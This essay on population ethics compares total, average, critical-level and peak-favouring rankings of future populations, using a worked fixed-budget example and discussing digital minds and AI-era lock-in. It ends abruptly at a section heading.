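# Averages, Peaks, Floors and Spread: Which Distribution of Wellbeing Should an AI-Shaped Future Aim For?

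## What a rule for valuing the future has to decide

Population axiology is the part of moral philosophy that ranks possible populations from worse to better. The populations may differ in size, in who their members are and in how well those members' lives go. In a typical problem, a civilisation with a limited stock of matter and energy could support a vast number of modestly happy minds, a few ecstatic ones, or a population designed so cautiously that none of its members ever suffers. It probably can't have all three, because the resources that make one mind ecstatic could have supported many ordinary ones, and a guarantee against suffering rules out any kind of mind that might turn out to be miserable.

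Different rules can favour very different futures. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares two kinds of rule in its essay *No Easy Eutopia*, assuming a fixed amount of resources. On the total view, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare, the ideal future might hold enormous numbers of beings who each fare comparatively poorly, and a small population of splendid lives would miss almost all the possible value. On views that count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level, the reverse could be true. An AI system that helped to plan the future would act on some ranking of outcomes, even if nobody had written it down.

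### Welfare levels, axiologies and value specifications

A welfare level is a number that measures how well a life (or, on some theories, a single experience) goes for the one who has it. Zero is neutral and anything below zero is bad. Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, that philosophers usually take the scale to be cardinal, meaning that ratios of differences make sense, so the step from 2 to 6 is twice the step from 6 to 8.

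Some views also need the welfare scale's zero point to be set correctly. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, compare 4 people at welfare 50 with 16 people at welfare 25. The totals are 200 and 400, so the total view favours the larger group, while the average view, which ranks outcomes by welfare per life, favours the smaller. Now suppose the zero point was set too low, and a life recorded at 20 is really only neutral. Correcting for this lowers the welfare levels to 30 and 5 and the totals to 120 and 80, so the total view now favours the smaller group, as the average view still does. People who disagree about which lives are worth living can therefore seem to disagree about how to add up welfare.

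What makes a life go well is a separate dispute. The main candidates are pleasure, the satisfaction of desires, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship. Forethought observes that these accounts mostly have the same implications for how to help people today, because money, education and health promote all of them. Their implications would differ for beings that engineers could design from scratch, who might live in bliss without knowledge or friends. Here, a welfare level means how well a life goes according to whichever account is right.

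An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes from worse to better. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) uses "outcome" to mean, roughly, a complete history of everything. An axiology covers less than a full morality because it doesn't settle what people may do to bring about a better outcome. Someone can therefore hold the total view and still deny that anybody may push existing people aside to make room for happier ones. Greaves argues that even moral theories with strict limits like this need an axiology as one of their parts, because no plausible theory ignores the overall good entirely.

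A value specification is a formula, text or training signal that sets what an AI system should treat as better or worse. It can contain an axiology that nobody chose. For example, one company might train an assistant to raise the average satisfaction of its users, while a rival trains one to raise the sum. The two signals favour the same behaviour as long as the number of users stays the same, but they can favour different behaviour once the assistants can affect that number. The engineers may never have noticed that they were choosing between the two.

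### What the rule has to settle

That example generalises. Greaves points out that the sum, the average and various compromises between them all give the same ranking when the same number of people exist either way, so agreement about fixed populations doesn't settle how to rank outcomes when the number varies. Even for a fixed population, there is disagreement about how to weigh gains to different people. Simple addition treats raising one person's wellbeing from 1 to 2 as equal to raising another's from 8 to 9, but many philosophers don't think the two gains matter equally.

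Then there is the trade between numbers and quality. *Population Ethics*, an introductory article, draws each population as a rectangle whose width is the number of people and whose height is their average welfare. The total view looks only at the area, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good, at 1,000 units each. The average view looks only at the height. Intermediate views amount to some exchange rate between width and height, which may itself change as the rectangle gets wider. (The flat top of the rectangle hides something too: 100 people at an average of 10 may include some in agony.)

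Adding wellbeing across lives lets one person's happiness cancel another's suffering, so a life at −5 and a life at +5 sum to zero. Cancelling may be reasonable within a single life, since the scale could be set by finding out how much happiness a person would accept in return for a given amount of suffering. Between two lives, though, the happiness goes to someone other than the sufferer, a difference that the sum tends to hide. A person can therefore accept the scale but reject cancelling between lives, and much of the disagreement about suffering is over whether to allow it.

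Finally, people and machines choose actions, which lead to outcomes with various probabilities. Mogensen therefore treats population axiology and decision theory as separate subjects. This matters because two people can rank every certain outcome identically and still disagree about gambles. Suppose both rank outcomes by total welfare, but one values the total itself and the other values its square root. They must choose between a sure total of 36 and a coin toss between 100 and 0. The first person prefers the toss, because its expected value is 50, which is more than 36. The second prefers the sure total, because its value is 6 and the toss has an expected value of only ½ × 10 = 5.

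Forethought defines how much value a future has in terms of which risks are worth taking. On its definition, a near-best future is more than twice as good as another future if a 50–50 gamble between the near-best future and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future.

### Spread and risk

The word "variance" invites a confusion here, because it can refer to differences between lives or to differences between ways things might turn out. Two small examples, each involving two people, keep these apart:

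- Spread: one life at 9 and one at 1 for certain, against two lives at 5 for certain.
- Risk: a coin toss that puts both lives at 9 or both at 1, against two lives at 5 for certain.

The variance is 16 in both examples. In the spread example, one person is certain to end up at 1 while their neighbour is at 9, whereas in the risk example the two people always fare equally well but may both end up at 1. People understandably confuse spread with risk, because someone about to become one of the two people, without knowing which, would face an even chance of 9 or 1 in either example.

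From here on, "risk" means uncertainty about the value of the whole outcome. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets the life at 9 and which the life at 1, each of them faces a gamble, but on any view that treats people alike the outcome is equally good whichever way the coin lands, so there is spread without risk. A person can therefore object to inequality without objecting to gambles with the whole future, or the reverse. The guarantee against suffering in the opening choice involves both spread and risk, because it rules out any life below zero however things turn out.

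### Why scale and technology sharpen the choice

For most of history these questions had little practical importance, since no one could choose between a world of 4 people at 50 and a world of 16 at 25. One reason to think this could change is the quantity of resources within reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the cosmos a civilisation starting from Earth could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light leaving now will never reach galaxies that are currently more than 16.5 billion light years away. The region within that distance holds less than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can observe, but that is still about 20 billion galaxies, with between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

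If spacecraft could travel at only a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach about a thousandth as much matter as these figures suggest. Ord notes that the limits would also need recalculating if the standard cosmological model is wrong about accelerating expansion. In either case, the amount of reachable matter would still be far from small.

Waiting to choose a rule would lose only a small fraction of the universe we could reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so waiting a million years would lose around one part in 5,000. Ord infers that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what the civilisation achieved in each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion. This seems right on the total view, or any other view that makes value proportional to resources. On the average view, losing a galaxy might not reduce value at all. So how long it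 is worth waiting to pick a better rule depends partly on which rule we use to judge the delay.

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, would make the trade-offs far cleaner. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, set out several ways in which such a mind might get much more welfare out of a given resource than a human can:

- Software copies quickly and exactly, so a population could grow until it ran out of hardware.
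- A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year (their hypothetical figures), the same energy would buy 120 times as much life.
- Given enough hardware, a humanlike digital mind could probably think thousands of times faster than a person, and so live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.
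- Designers could loosen the boredom and tolerance that wear human pleasures down, and might be able to create pleasures stronger than any a human brain can have.

The last possibility is the most speculative, but there is an evolutionary argument for it. An animal caught in a fire can lose all its future offspring in moments, while no single meal or mating affects its reproduction nearly as much per second. Natural selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, and an engineer would be under no such pressure.

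Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) describes how a civilisation could search possible designs for digital minds, find those that yield the most welfare per unit of resource, and then copy and rerun them at enormous scale. Until now, the tools societies have had for shaping a population have usually changed several things at once. A civilisation with digital minds could set the number of lives, their quality and the differences between them more or less separately, so its rule for valuing the future would determine most of what it built.

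Whether such minds would have any welfare is disputed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of expert forecasts, collects considerations on each side. A system might have welfare without any subjective experience if welfare can consist in something other than pleasure. But the capacities for welfare and subjective experience seem closely linked in every living thing we know of. Such minds would also be hard to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that the same hardware and software may serve many roles at once, which makes it hard to say where one being with moral claims ends and the next begins. This problem affects some views more than others. If a thousand identical running copies make up the whole population, counting them as one mind or as a thousand changes the total by a factor of a thousand but doesn't change the average.

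The remaining reason for urgency is that early decisions may last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. In one, a dominant power wants to make a constitution permanent after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a human can). It aligns an AGI to enforce the constitution, gives it the means to do so, and stores copies of its neural weights in several places. If later versions start to drift, the original can be reloaded to check them. Designers could also choose the preferences of new beings, most of whom would probably be AIs. And if star systems turn out to be easy to defend, whoever holds them first may keep them.

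The obvious objection is that history has been in constant flux and the effects of nearly everything fade. The essay replies that much of the flux came from death, from children who did not share their parents' values, from new technology and from rivalry, and that each of these could weaken or stop. It offers a personal guess, with no model behind it, that the expected variance in the value of the future (variance in the sense of risk) will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Ord warns, however, that the values of a civilisation spread over many galaxies might drift until its original aims failed. Even so, a modest chance that an early value specification governs billions of galaxies is enough to justify care, especially if Forethought is right that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value.

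### Can anyone compare welfare between beings?

Every view mentioned so far assumes that welfare comes in amounts that can be compared between beings. Many economists reject this. According to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most of them accept Lionel Robbins's position from the 1930s that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people".

*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List 2002) separates three comparisons that this denial lumps together. They are comparisons of levels (is Ann better off than Ben?), units (does Ann gain more than Ben loses?) and positions relative to a shared zero (is Ann's life above neutral, and is Ben's?). Ranking outcomes by their worst-off life requires comparing only levels, and adding up gains and losses in a fixed population requires comparing only units. Once population size can vary,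 the total view needs units and a shared zero, while the average view needs levels and units but not the zero. Giving priority to lives below neutral also requires knowing where neutral is.

List agrees with Robbins that observation alone never settles how one person's welfare compares with another's, because rival ways of assigning the numbers fit all the same evidence. But List replies that translation between languages has the same problem, on W. V. Quine's account, and people still translate by relying on long-standing conventions. People can compare welfare in a similar way if they assume a fixed link between welfare and something observable, or give certain states of affairs a moral significance of their own. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, presents a model in which only some pairs of mental states are comparable.

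This defence is reasonable for humans, who share a biology and a repertoire of behaviour, but weaker for digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom explain that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't help, because it measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of an agent's preferences by a thousand would therefore change none of its observable choices. Methods that avoid this problem by giving every agent equal weight might count a digital thermostat as much as a person. The assumption of comparability is therefore weakest in the cases where the numbers are largest. Most of the views would have nothing to rank without it, so the usual approach is to keep it while recognising that it may fail.

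### A fixed-budget example

An artificial case makes it possible to set the views side by side. A civilisation has a budget R to spend on lives. A life at welfare level w costs 1 + w², and no life can go above w = 10. The civilisation may mix lives at different levels as it likes, provided that the costs stay within the budget:

$$\sum_i \left(1 + w_i^2\right) \le R, \qquad w_i \le 10$$

If all the lives are at the same level, the budget pays for R/(1 + w²) of them.

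The 1 represents the resources needed to run a mind at all, even one whose life is neutral. Because of the w² term, each further improvement takes more resources than the one before. A life at level 1 takes 2 units, a life at level 3 takes 10, and a life at level 10 takes 101. Raising one life from level 9 to level 10 takes 19 units, more than the 17 needed for an entire life at level 4.

All these numbers are invented, and the cap at 10 is arbitrary. Nobody knows what resources welfare would require in a civilisation that could design its own minds, and if Shulman and Bostrom are right about engineered pleasure, high levels might require considerably fewer than the square implies. But the example preserves the conflict in the opening choice, where better lives mean fewer lives. Each view then has to specify which w, or which mixture of levels, is best and how many lives there should be.

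## Maximising the sum or the average

Three formulas give the simplest answers to what a civilisation should build with its budget. Write n for the number of lives that ever exist, w_i for the welfare level of the i-th life, and w̄ for the average level. Then:

$$V_{\text{total}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = n\bar{w}, \qquad V_{\text{average}} = \bar{w}, \qquad V_{\text{critical}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i - k) = n(\bar{w} - k)$$

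Here k is the critical level. If k is 1, a life at level 3 adds 2 to the value of the outcome and a life at 0.5 subtracts 0.5. The total view is the case where k is zero.

For a fixed population of n people, the formulas rank outcomes in the same order, because the total is n times the average and the critical-level value is the total minus n times k. This agreement may be why the difference between the formulas went unnoticed for so long. Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, quotes Henry Sidgwick's complaint that many utilitarians had "substantially overlooked" it. Sidgwick thought that a population should keep growing until total happiness reached its maximum, even if average happiness had started to fall long before.

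The formulas can rank outcomes differently when population size varies. If one life at level 3 is added to ten lives at level 5, the total rises from 50 to 53, but the average falls from 5 to about 4.8. With a critical level of 4, the value falls from 10 to 9.

The case for the total view, as *Population Ethics* puts it, is that "happy people are good" and that more of a good thing is better. Almost everyone would agree that a world of 8 billion people is better than a world with just one, slightly happier person, and only a view that gives some weight to the number of people can explain why.

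In *The Sum of Averages*, one of the few recent defences of averaging, Grill (2023) replies that a large total may come from flourishing lives or just from a great many poor ones, whereas a high average means that the population in general is doing well. On Grill's account, averaging therefore "treats well-being as a truly collective property of a population". People with this intuition think the number of future people hardly matters, as long as there are enough for rich and varied lives and humanity continues.

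The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson developed the critical-level view, which adds up wellbeing like the total view but sets a higher standard for when an extra life counts as a gain. As Greaves points out, both views have the attractive feature that an extra life's contribution depends only on how well that life goes, not on how many other people there are or how they fare.

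### What each view would build

In the fixed-budget example, a life at level w uses 1 + w² units of resources, so each unit yields w/(1 + w²) units of welfare. The derivative is (1 − w²)/(1 + w²)², which is positive below w = 1 and negative above it. The yield therefore peaks at w = 1, at half a unit of welfare per unit of resources. Mixing levels can't raise the total, because no level yields more than this. So on the total view, the best outcome is R/2 lives at level 1.

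The average view ranks a population highest when every life in it is at the cap, w = 10. It ranks one such life, which uses only 101 units of the budget, equal to the R/101 such lives that the whole budget could support, and above about R/99 lives at level 9.9.

On the critical-level view, each unit of resources yields (w − k)/(1 + w²). Setting the derivative to zero gives w² − 2kw − 1 = 0, and the positive root is

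$$w = k + \sqrt{k^2 + 1}$$

With a critical level of k = 1, the best level is about 2.41. Each life then uses about 6.8 units, so the budget supports roughly 0.15R lives. The best level rises with k and reaches the cap at k = 4.95. For k from 4.95 to just below 10, the best level is the cap on both the critical-level view and the average view, but on the critical-level view it is still better to have all R/101 lives than one.

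| View | Best welfare level | Number of lives | Share of the greatest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | R/2 | 100% |
| Critical level, k = 1 | about 2.41 | about 0.15R | about 71% |
| Critical level, k from 4.95 to just below 10 | 10 | R/101 | about 20% |
| Average | 10 | anything from 1 to R/101 | at most about 20% |

So filling the budget with the best possible lives produces about a fifth of the total wellbeing available. Conversely, with a critical level of 1, the future with the most total wellbeing is worth zero, the same as an empty universe.

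### The Repugnant Conclusion

Level 1 is already low on a scale that runs to 10, and the total view can favour lives much worse than that. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) starts with population A, perhaps ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life. Population B has twice as many people, each more than half as well off, so it contains more happiness in total, "just as two bottles more than half-full hold more than a bottleful". Repeating the step eventually leads to Z, an enormous population of people who don't suffer but whose lives are barely worth living, because all they have is "muzak and potatoes".

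The Repugnant Conclusion is the claim that, however good A is, some large enough population like Z would be better. The total view implies this because ten billion lives at level 10 add up to 100 billion, and any number of lives above a trillion at level 0.1 adds up to more. As Arrhenius notes, the total view could avoid the conclusion only if there were a limit on how many lives are possible.

A finite budget is a limit of this kind. Parfit observes that it takes many resources to bring a life up to the point where it begins to be worth living, and that these resources add nothing to the sum of happiness. The 1 in the cost formula of the fixed-budget example represents this overhead. If the overhead were c instead, the best level on the total view would be the square root of c. With an overhead of 0.01, the best use of the budget would be 50R lives at level 0.1. So the smaller the overhead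 of running a mind, the closer the total view's best future within the budget comes to Z. This matters if digital minds turn out to need as few resources as Shulman and Bostrom suggest they might.

Parfit would not accept high overheads as a defence of the total view anyway. Suppose someone believes that only preventing suffering matters, and so must regard the painless destruction of all life as the best outcome. Even if nobody could bring this outcome about, the fact that the belief ranks it first would still count against the belief.

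### The Mere Addition Paradox

Giving up the total view isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because Parfit also argues towards it from premises that many people accept for other reasons. A course handout from Pomona College (2021) illustrates this argument with numbers on a scale where 1.0 is a very good life.

1. A is a population of 100 people at 1.0. A+ contains the same 100 people, plus another 100 at 0.4 who live across an ocean that nobody has crossed. The extra people have lives worth living, their existence harms no one, and the inequality isn't the result of any injustice. So A+ is not worse than A.
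2. Now suppose that everyone in A+ moves to 0.8, an outcome that Parfit calls Divided B. The better-off group loses 0.2 each and the worse-off group gains 0.4 each. The total rises from 140 to 160, the average rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the inequality disappears. So Divided B is better than A+.
3. Someone crosses the ocean, and the two groups become one population of 200 people at 0.8, which is B. Nobody's welfare has changed, so B is exactly as good as Divided B.

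B is therefore better than something that is not worse than A, so B can't be worse than A, though most people believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* adds that if any two populations are comparable, B must be better than A, and that the same reasoning leads from B to a larger, worse-off population C, and eventually to Z. With the proportions used here, ten rounds turn 100 people at 1.0 into 102,400 people at about 0.11.

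The argument can look like a trick, since the original 100 people do end up worse off. Parfit responds by supposing that A+ was the actual state of the world in some past century and never changed. Most people would still say that it would not have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and that a change to B would have been an improvement.

Rejecting step 2 means believing that a loss to the best-off matters more than a larger gain to an equal number of worse-off people. Rejecting step 1 is easier, but it means believing that the existence of 100 people with worthwhile lives was bad in itself. Parfit insists that people who reject step 1 must find this belief believable on its own, and can't adopt it merely because it avoids the paradox.

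The average view rejects step 1, because A+ has an average of 0.7 and A has an average of 1.0. A critical-level view with k = 0.5 also rejects it, scoring A at 50 and A+ at 40. But it scores B at 60, so it still ranks B above A. The sequence stops only at the next stage, where 400 people at 0.64 score 56, which is less than B. A positive critical level limits how far numbers can substitute for quality, but still allows some substitution.

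### Defences of the Repugnant Conclusion

Some philosophers accept the conclusion and try to explain why it seems repugnant. One explanation is that people are bad at grasping large numbers, so they underestimate the total value of a vast number of small goods. Parfit thinks Z is easy enough to imagine, since we only need to picture one drab life and suppose there are very many like it. This reply seems incomplete, because people who can imagine Z in this way might still fail to grasp how much value so many lives add up to.

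Another defence, from Torbjörn Tännsjö, is that most people, including those in rich countries, live close to the neutral level, so Z would be much less alien than it sounds. Arrhenius replies that if this is true, the present world is worse than we thought, but it doesn't show how a population with very high welfare compares with one with very low welfare. The objection can also be restated without assuming anything about where ordinary lives fall on the scale, because the total view implies that enough lives consisting of one minute of slight happiness would be better than any population living as well as people in rich countries do now. *Population Ethics* mentions the suggestion that a life of muzak and potatoes might be below neutral, in which case Parfit's example misleads, but this doesn't answer the objection about one-minute lives either.

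The most interesting defence is that the rival views have similar implications. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, consider choices about which lives to add to an existing population. If 100 people live at level −10, adding ten lives at level 10 would raise the average to about −8.2, while adding 10,000 lives at level 0.1 would raise it to zero. The average view therefore favours adding the 10,000 lives. It would favour them over the ten even if they were at exactly zero, which the total view would not.

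This example needs a background population that is worse off than the drab lives. Defenders of the average view can't easily dismiss it as a special case for that reason while relying on Z, which is a pretty special case itself. Arrhenius proves that no axiology satisfies every condition on certain lists of plausible ones. His proofs also weaken the objection based on Z, since accepting the Repugnant Conclusion is one way to avoid the conflict in each of them.

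Opinion has shifted somewhat. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), written by 29 researchers, states that a theory can be adequate without avoiding the conclusion. According to a summary by Spears (2021), one of the 29, some of them think the conclusion is true, others are unsure but wouldn't mind if it were, and others think it makes no sense. Readers of the summary fairly complained that the statement contains little argument, but it does show that specialists now disagree about whether the repugnant conclusion alone is enough reason to reject the total view.

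### Troubles for the average view

The average view ranks a population of any size with very high welfare below a single person whose welfare is slightly higher. Arrhenius calls this the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion.

The average view can also favour adding miserable lives over adding good ones. In Arrhenius's example, one person exists at level 11. Adding nine people at level 1 would lower the average to 2, while adding one person at level −3 would lower it only to 4. The average view therefore ranks adding the one miserable life above adding the nine worthwhile ones. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. *Population Ethics* considers the name misleading, because the average view still treats adding the life at −3 as bad, but treats adding the nine lives at level 1 as worse.

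Erik Carlson, whom Arrhenius quotes, finds some verdicts of this kind reasonable. A large, very happy population plus one person just below neutral may be better than the same population plus a far larger number of people whose lives are barely worth living. But this defence doesn't extend to a world that is already terrible. If one person exists at −100, the average view implies that creating a million people at −99 would be an improvement, and "sadistic" seems an apt word for that verdict.

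Another objection that goes back to Parfit is that the average view makes the value of a new life depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose we believe that the average welfare of everyone who has lived so far is 5, so a new life at 6 would seem to make things better. Egyptologists then discover that ancient lives were so good that the average is really 7. The average view now implies that the new life would make things worse, although nothing about that life or its effects has changed.

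The dependence on the past also has practical consequences. Budolfson and Spears argue that, because people in the future will probably be better off than people in the past, the average view can favour a larger future population even if its members are somewhat worse off than those of a smaller one. If 100 past lives averaged 2, then 100 future lives at level 8 would bring the overall average to 5, but 300 future lives at level 7 would bring it to 5.75. The average view's indifference in the fixed-budget example also depends on nobody else existing. If there is a past population averaging less than 10, R/101 lives at the cap are better than one. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* shows that the average view converges to a critical-level view as the background population grows.

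### Grill's sum of averages

Grill tries to keep the appeal of averaging without the Egyptology. Each life belongs to the year in which it starts. The value of a year is the average lifetime welfare a_t of the lives that start in it, and the value of the whole population is the sum over all years:

$$V = \sum_{t} a_t$$

Discoveries about ancient Egypt change the value of ancient years and have no effect on whether a birth this year makes things better.

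The choice of birth year may look arbitrary, but the obvious alternative fails. Suppose that each life counted in every year it lasted. Grill imagines two people, one of whom lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. The other could live to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. In the first case the average is 70 for 80 years, which sums to 5,600. In the second it is 69 for 70 years and then 90 for ten years, which sums to 5,730. The earlier death would make the outcome better despite being worse for the person who dies. Counting each life only at its start avoids this. (Years without births would create odd jumps in value, so Grill smooths the averages over a window of 31 years.)

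Adding up years brings back a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, as Thomas Hurka pointed out decades earlier. On a scale where 1 is close to neutral and 1,000 is an extremely good life, 5 million years at an average of 1,000 are worth no more than 5 billion years at an average of 1. Grill is inclined to accept this, because it is more plausible that humanity's survival is valuable than that its size is. For those who can't accept it, Grill suggests giving extra weight to high averages, so that a period of low welfare must be much longer to match a short period of high welfare.

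The fixed-budget example illustrates Hurka's point starkly. If we ignore the smoothing, the way to give a year an average of a that uses the least of the budget is to create one person at level a, which takes 1 + a². With unlimited time, the best plan on Grill's formula is therefore one birth a year at level 1 for R/2 years. This is the total view's plan, except that the births have to be spread out over time. One life at level 10 each year would be best only if the civilisation had at most R/101 years left. So the high quality of life that attracts people to averaging depends on time being scarce.

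Grill concedes that a succession of solitary people, each cloning herself on her deathbed, could score very well, and suggests that this future seems to lack culture and diversity rather than welfare. A more damaging concession is that if the population turned out to be twice as large as we thought, an improvement to one existing person's life would count for half as much. Grill finds this implausible and concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future lives with positive welfare. This restriction also removes the case of the million people at −99, but it leaves existing people and miserable future lives to some other rule, and nobody has yet said how to combine the two rules.

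### Troubles for the critical-level view

A positive critical level k stops lives at 0.1 from outweighing excellent ones, but enough lives just above k still can. Whether this is acceptable depends on how good a life at k is. If k is barely above neutral, the result is almost the original Repugnant Conclusion, but a high k counts a great many worthwhile lives as losses.

With k = 1, a thousand people at −10 contribute −11,000. Each life at 0.5 contributes −0.5, so more than 22,000 such lives would be worse than the thousand people in agony, although every one of them is worth living. Arrhenius shows that the same holds for any miserable population, however large it is and however badly its members suffer, and calls this the Very Sadistic Conclusion. Raising k makes the problem worse, because better lives then count as losses too and each loss is larger. This seems a worse result than the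 one the average view gives in Arrhenius's example of nine lives at level 1, since here good lives can count as bad without lowering anyone's average.

One response is to replace the critical level with a range. *The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome 1996) describes the intuition behind this, that creating people is neutral in itself. A critical level makes only one welfare level neutral. But extra lives at different levels can't all leave the world exactly as good as it was. If adding someone at 5 and adding the same person at 100 were both exactly as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other, and they clearly aren't. Critical-range views say instead that adding a life within the range makes the outcome neither better, worse nor equally good. *The structure of critical sets*, by Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, describes such an addition as "not necessarily undesirable",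 even if it isn't necessarily desirable or neutral either.

A range of critical levels that starts at zero and ends where lives become clearly good can avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. But it makes A and Z incomparable, when many people wanted A to rank higher. The fixed-budget example has the same problem. Suppose the range runs from 0 to 1, and one outcome is better than another only if it ranks higher at every critical level in the range. Filling the budget with lives at any single level between 1 and 2.41 is then defensible, and the view gives no way to choose among these futures, even though the one at level 1 contains more than three times as many people as the one at level 2.41.

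## Favouring the best lives and experiences

Someone who is confident that A, with its ten billion splendid lives, is better than Z may want a view that rewards quality directly. Peak-favouring views do this by giving the best lives or experiences more weight than their share of the sum. They take three main forms:

- The best-life view ranks outcomes by the welfare of the single best life in them.
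- Convex views add up value over all lives, but a life's value rises more than proportionally with its welfare. One life at level 10 might be worth a hundred lives at level 1 instead of ten.
- Superiority views hold that some goods outrank any amount of lesser ones, so that no quantity of muzak could make up for the loss of Mozart.

The best-life view is mainly of historical interest. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls found something close to it in Nietzsche, who sometimes gave absolute weight to the lives of great men such as Socrates and Goethe. Rawls distinguished this strict perfectionism, which makes human excellence the only aim, from a moderate kind that weighs excellence against other principles. Excellence isn't the same as welfare, though, since Goethe's work might have been just as great if he had been miserable.

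### Peaks on a fixed budget

On a convex view with exponent p, a life at level w is worth w^p, so each unit of the budget yields w^p/(1 + w²). For p below 2, the yield is highest at

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2-p}}$$

unless this exceeds the cap. The total view is the case where p is 1, which gives level 1 as before. With p = 1.5, the best level is √3, or about 1.73. Each life then takes 4 units, so the budget supports R/4 of them. With p = 2, the yield is 1 − 1/(1 + w²), which keeps rising with w, so the best level is the cap of 10. The preference for the cap is weak, however. Lives at level 5 would achieve 97% as much value, and there could be nearly four times as many of them.

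A convex view still favours many lives, because a second life at level 10 adds as much as the first. On the best-life view, one life at level 10 is enough, and it takes only 101 units. The civilisation could use the rest of the budget for lives at level 9, for lives at −10 or for nothing, and the outcome would be equally good on this view. Even on the average view, the lives at −10 would make the outcome worse.

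Under a superiority view, the best population depends on where the higher goods begin and whether they increase above that point. Suppose that all lives at level 5 or above contain them, that no lives below level 5 do, and that only their presence matters. The best plan is then to create as many lives as possible at exactly level 5. If the higher goods instead grow in proportion to how far a life is above level 5, each unit yields (w − 5)/(1 + w²), the same formula as for a critical level of 5, and the best level is again 10.

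| View | Best welfare level | Number of lives | Share of the greatest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, p = 1.5 | about 1.73 | R/4 | about 87% |
| Convex, p = 2 | 10 | R/101 | about 20% |
| Superiority, all-or-nothing from level 5 | 5 | R/26 | about 38% |
| Best-life | 10 | one is enough | almost none, if R is large |

Convex views don't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. With p = 2, ten billion lives at level 10 are worth a trillion, and a life at level 0.1 is worth 0.01. It therefore takes more than 100 trillion of these drab lives to outweigh A, compared with more than one trillion on the total view. These formulas also need a separate rule for bad lives, because squaring −5 gives 25.

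### Utility monsters

The total view, like a preference for peaks, can recommend a future that gives nearly everything to one ecstatic mind. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains more from any resources than other people lose by giving them up. Utilitarianism seems to imply that we should all be "sacrificed in the monster's maw". Parfit replies that the monster's life would have to be millions of times as worthwhile as ours, and that we can't test a principle against a life we can't dimly imagine. He thinks Z, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living, is the better objection because it gets the same result from a number of lives that we can imagine.

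Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could be real utility monsters. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. They distinguish this from a "super-patient", a more controversial idea, whose interests count for more because it has higher moral status. Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by being easy to copy, running fast and feeling stronger pleasures, but also in ways that depend on what welfare is. If welfare consists in satisfied preferences, engineers could design a mind whose only desire, that there be at least fourteen stars, is already satisfied. If welfare includes friendship and achievement, a digital mind might keep up more and deeper friendships than a human can, or pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation.

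Whether the total view favours a few giant minds or many tiny ones depends on how welfare grows with the resources a mind uses. Tiny minds produce the most welfare if it grows more slowly than resource use, and giant minds do if it grows faster. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if minds of human size turned out to be best. In the fixed-budget example, the w² term means that high welfare levels take a lot of resources. Suppose instead that a life at level w took only 1 + √w units and there was no cap. With 101 units, one life could reach level 10,000, while two lives sharing the units equally would reach about 2,450 each, or 4,900 in total. The total view would favour creating the single life, even though it gives no extra weight to high welfare.

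The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate one being outweighing us with many beings outweighing us together. Being easy to copy doesn't make a mind better at turning resources into its own wellbeing. This distinction matters on the best-life view, on which a billion copies are no better than one, but not on the total view. If each unit of resources produces a hundred times as much welfare in digital minds as in humans, the total is greatest when digital minds get everything, even if each of them lives at level 1.

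Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, on a simple utilitarian view, we ought to hand over all resources to existing super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once we are no longer useful. Other moral theories can forbid this, but humans could still lose out under them. If a government paid an equal basic income to humans and to rapidly multiplying digital minds, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If it instead gave priority to whoever would benefit most from the money, it would fund a year of life for a digital mind before a day of life for a human.

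Their proposed compromise would give 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, because the civilisation would be so rich.

### Goods that outrank any amount of others

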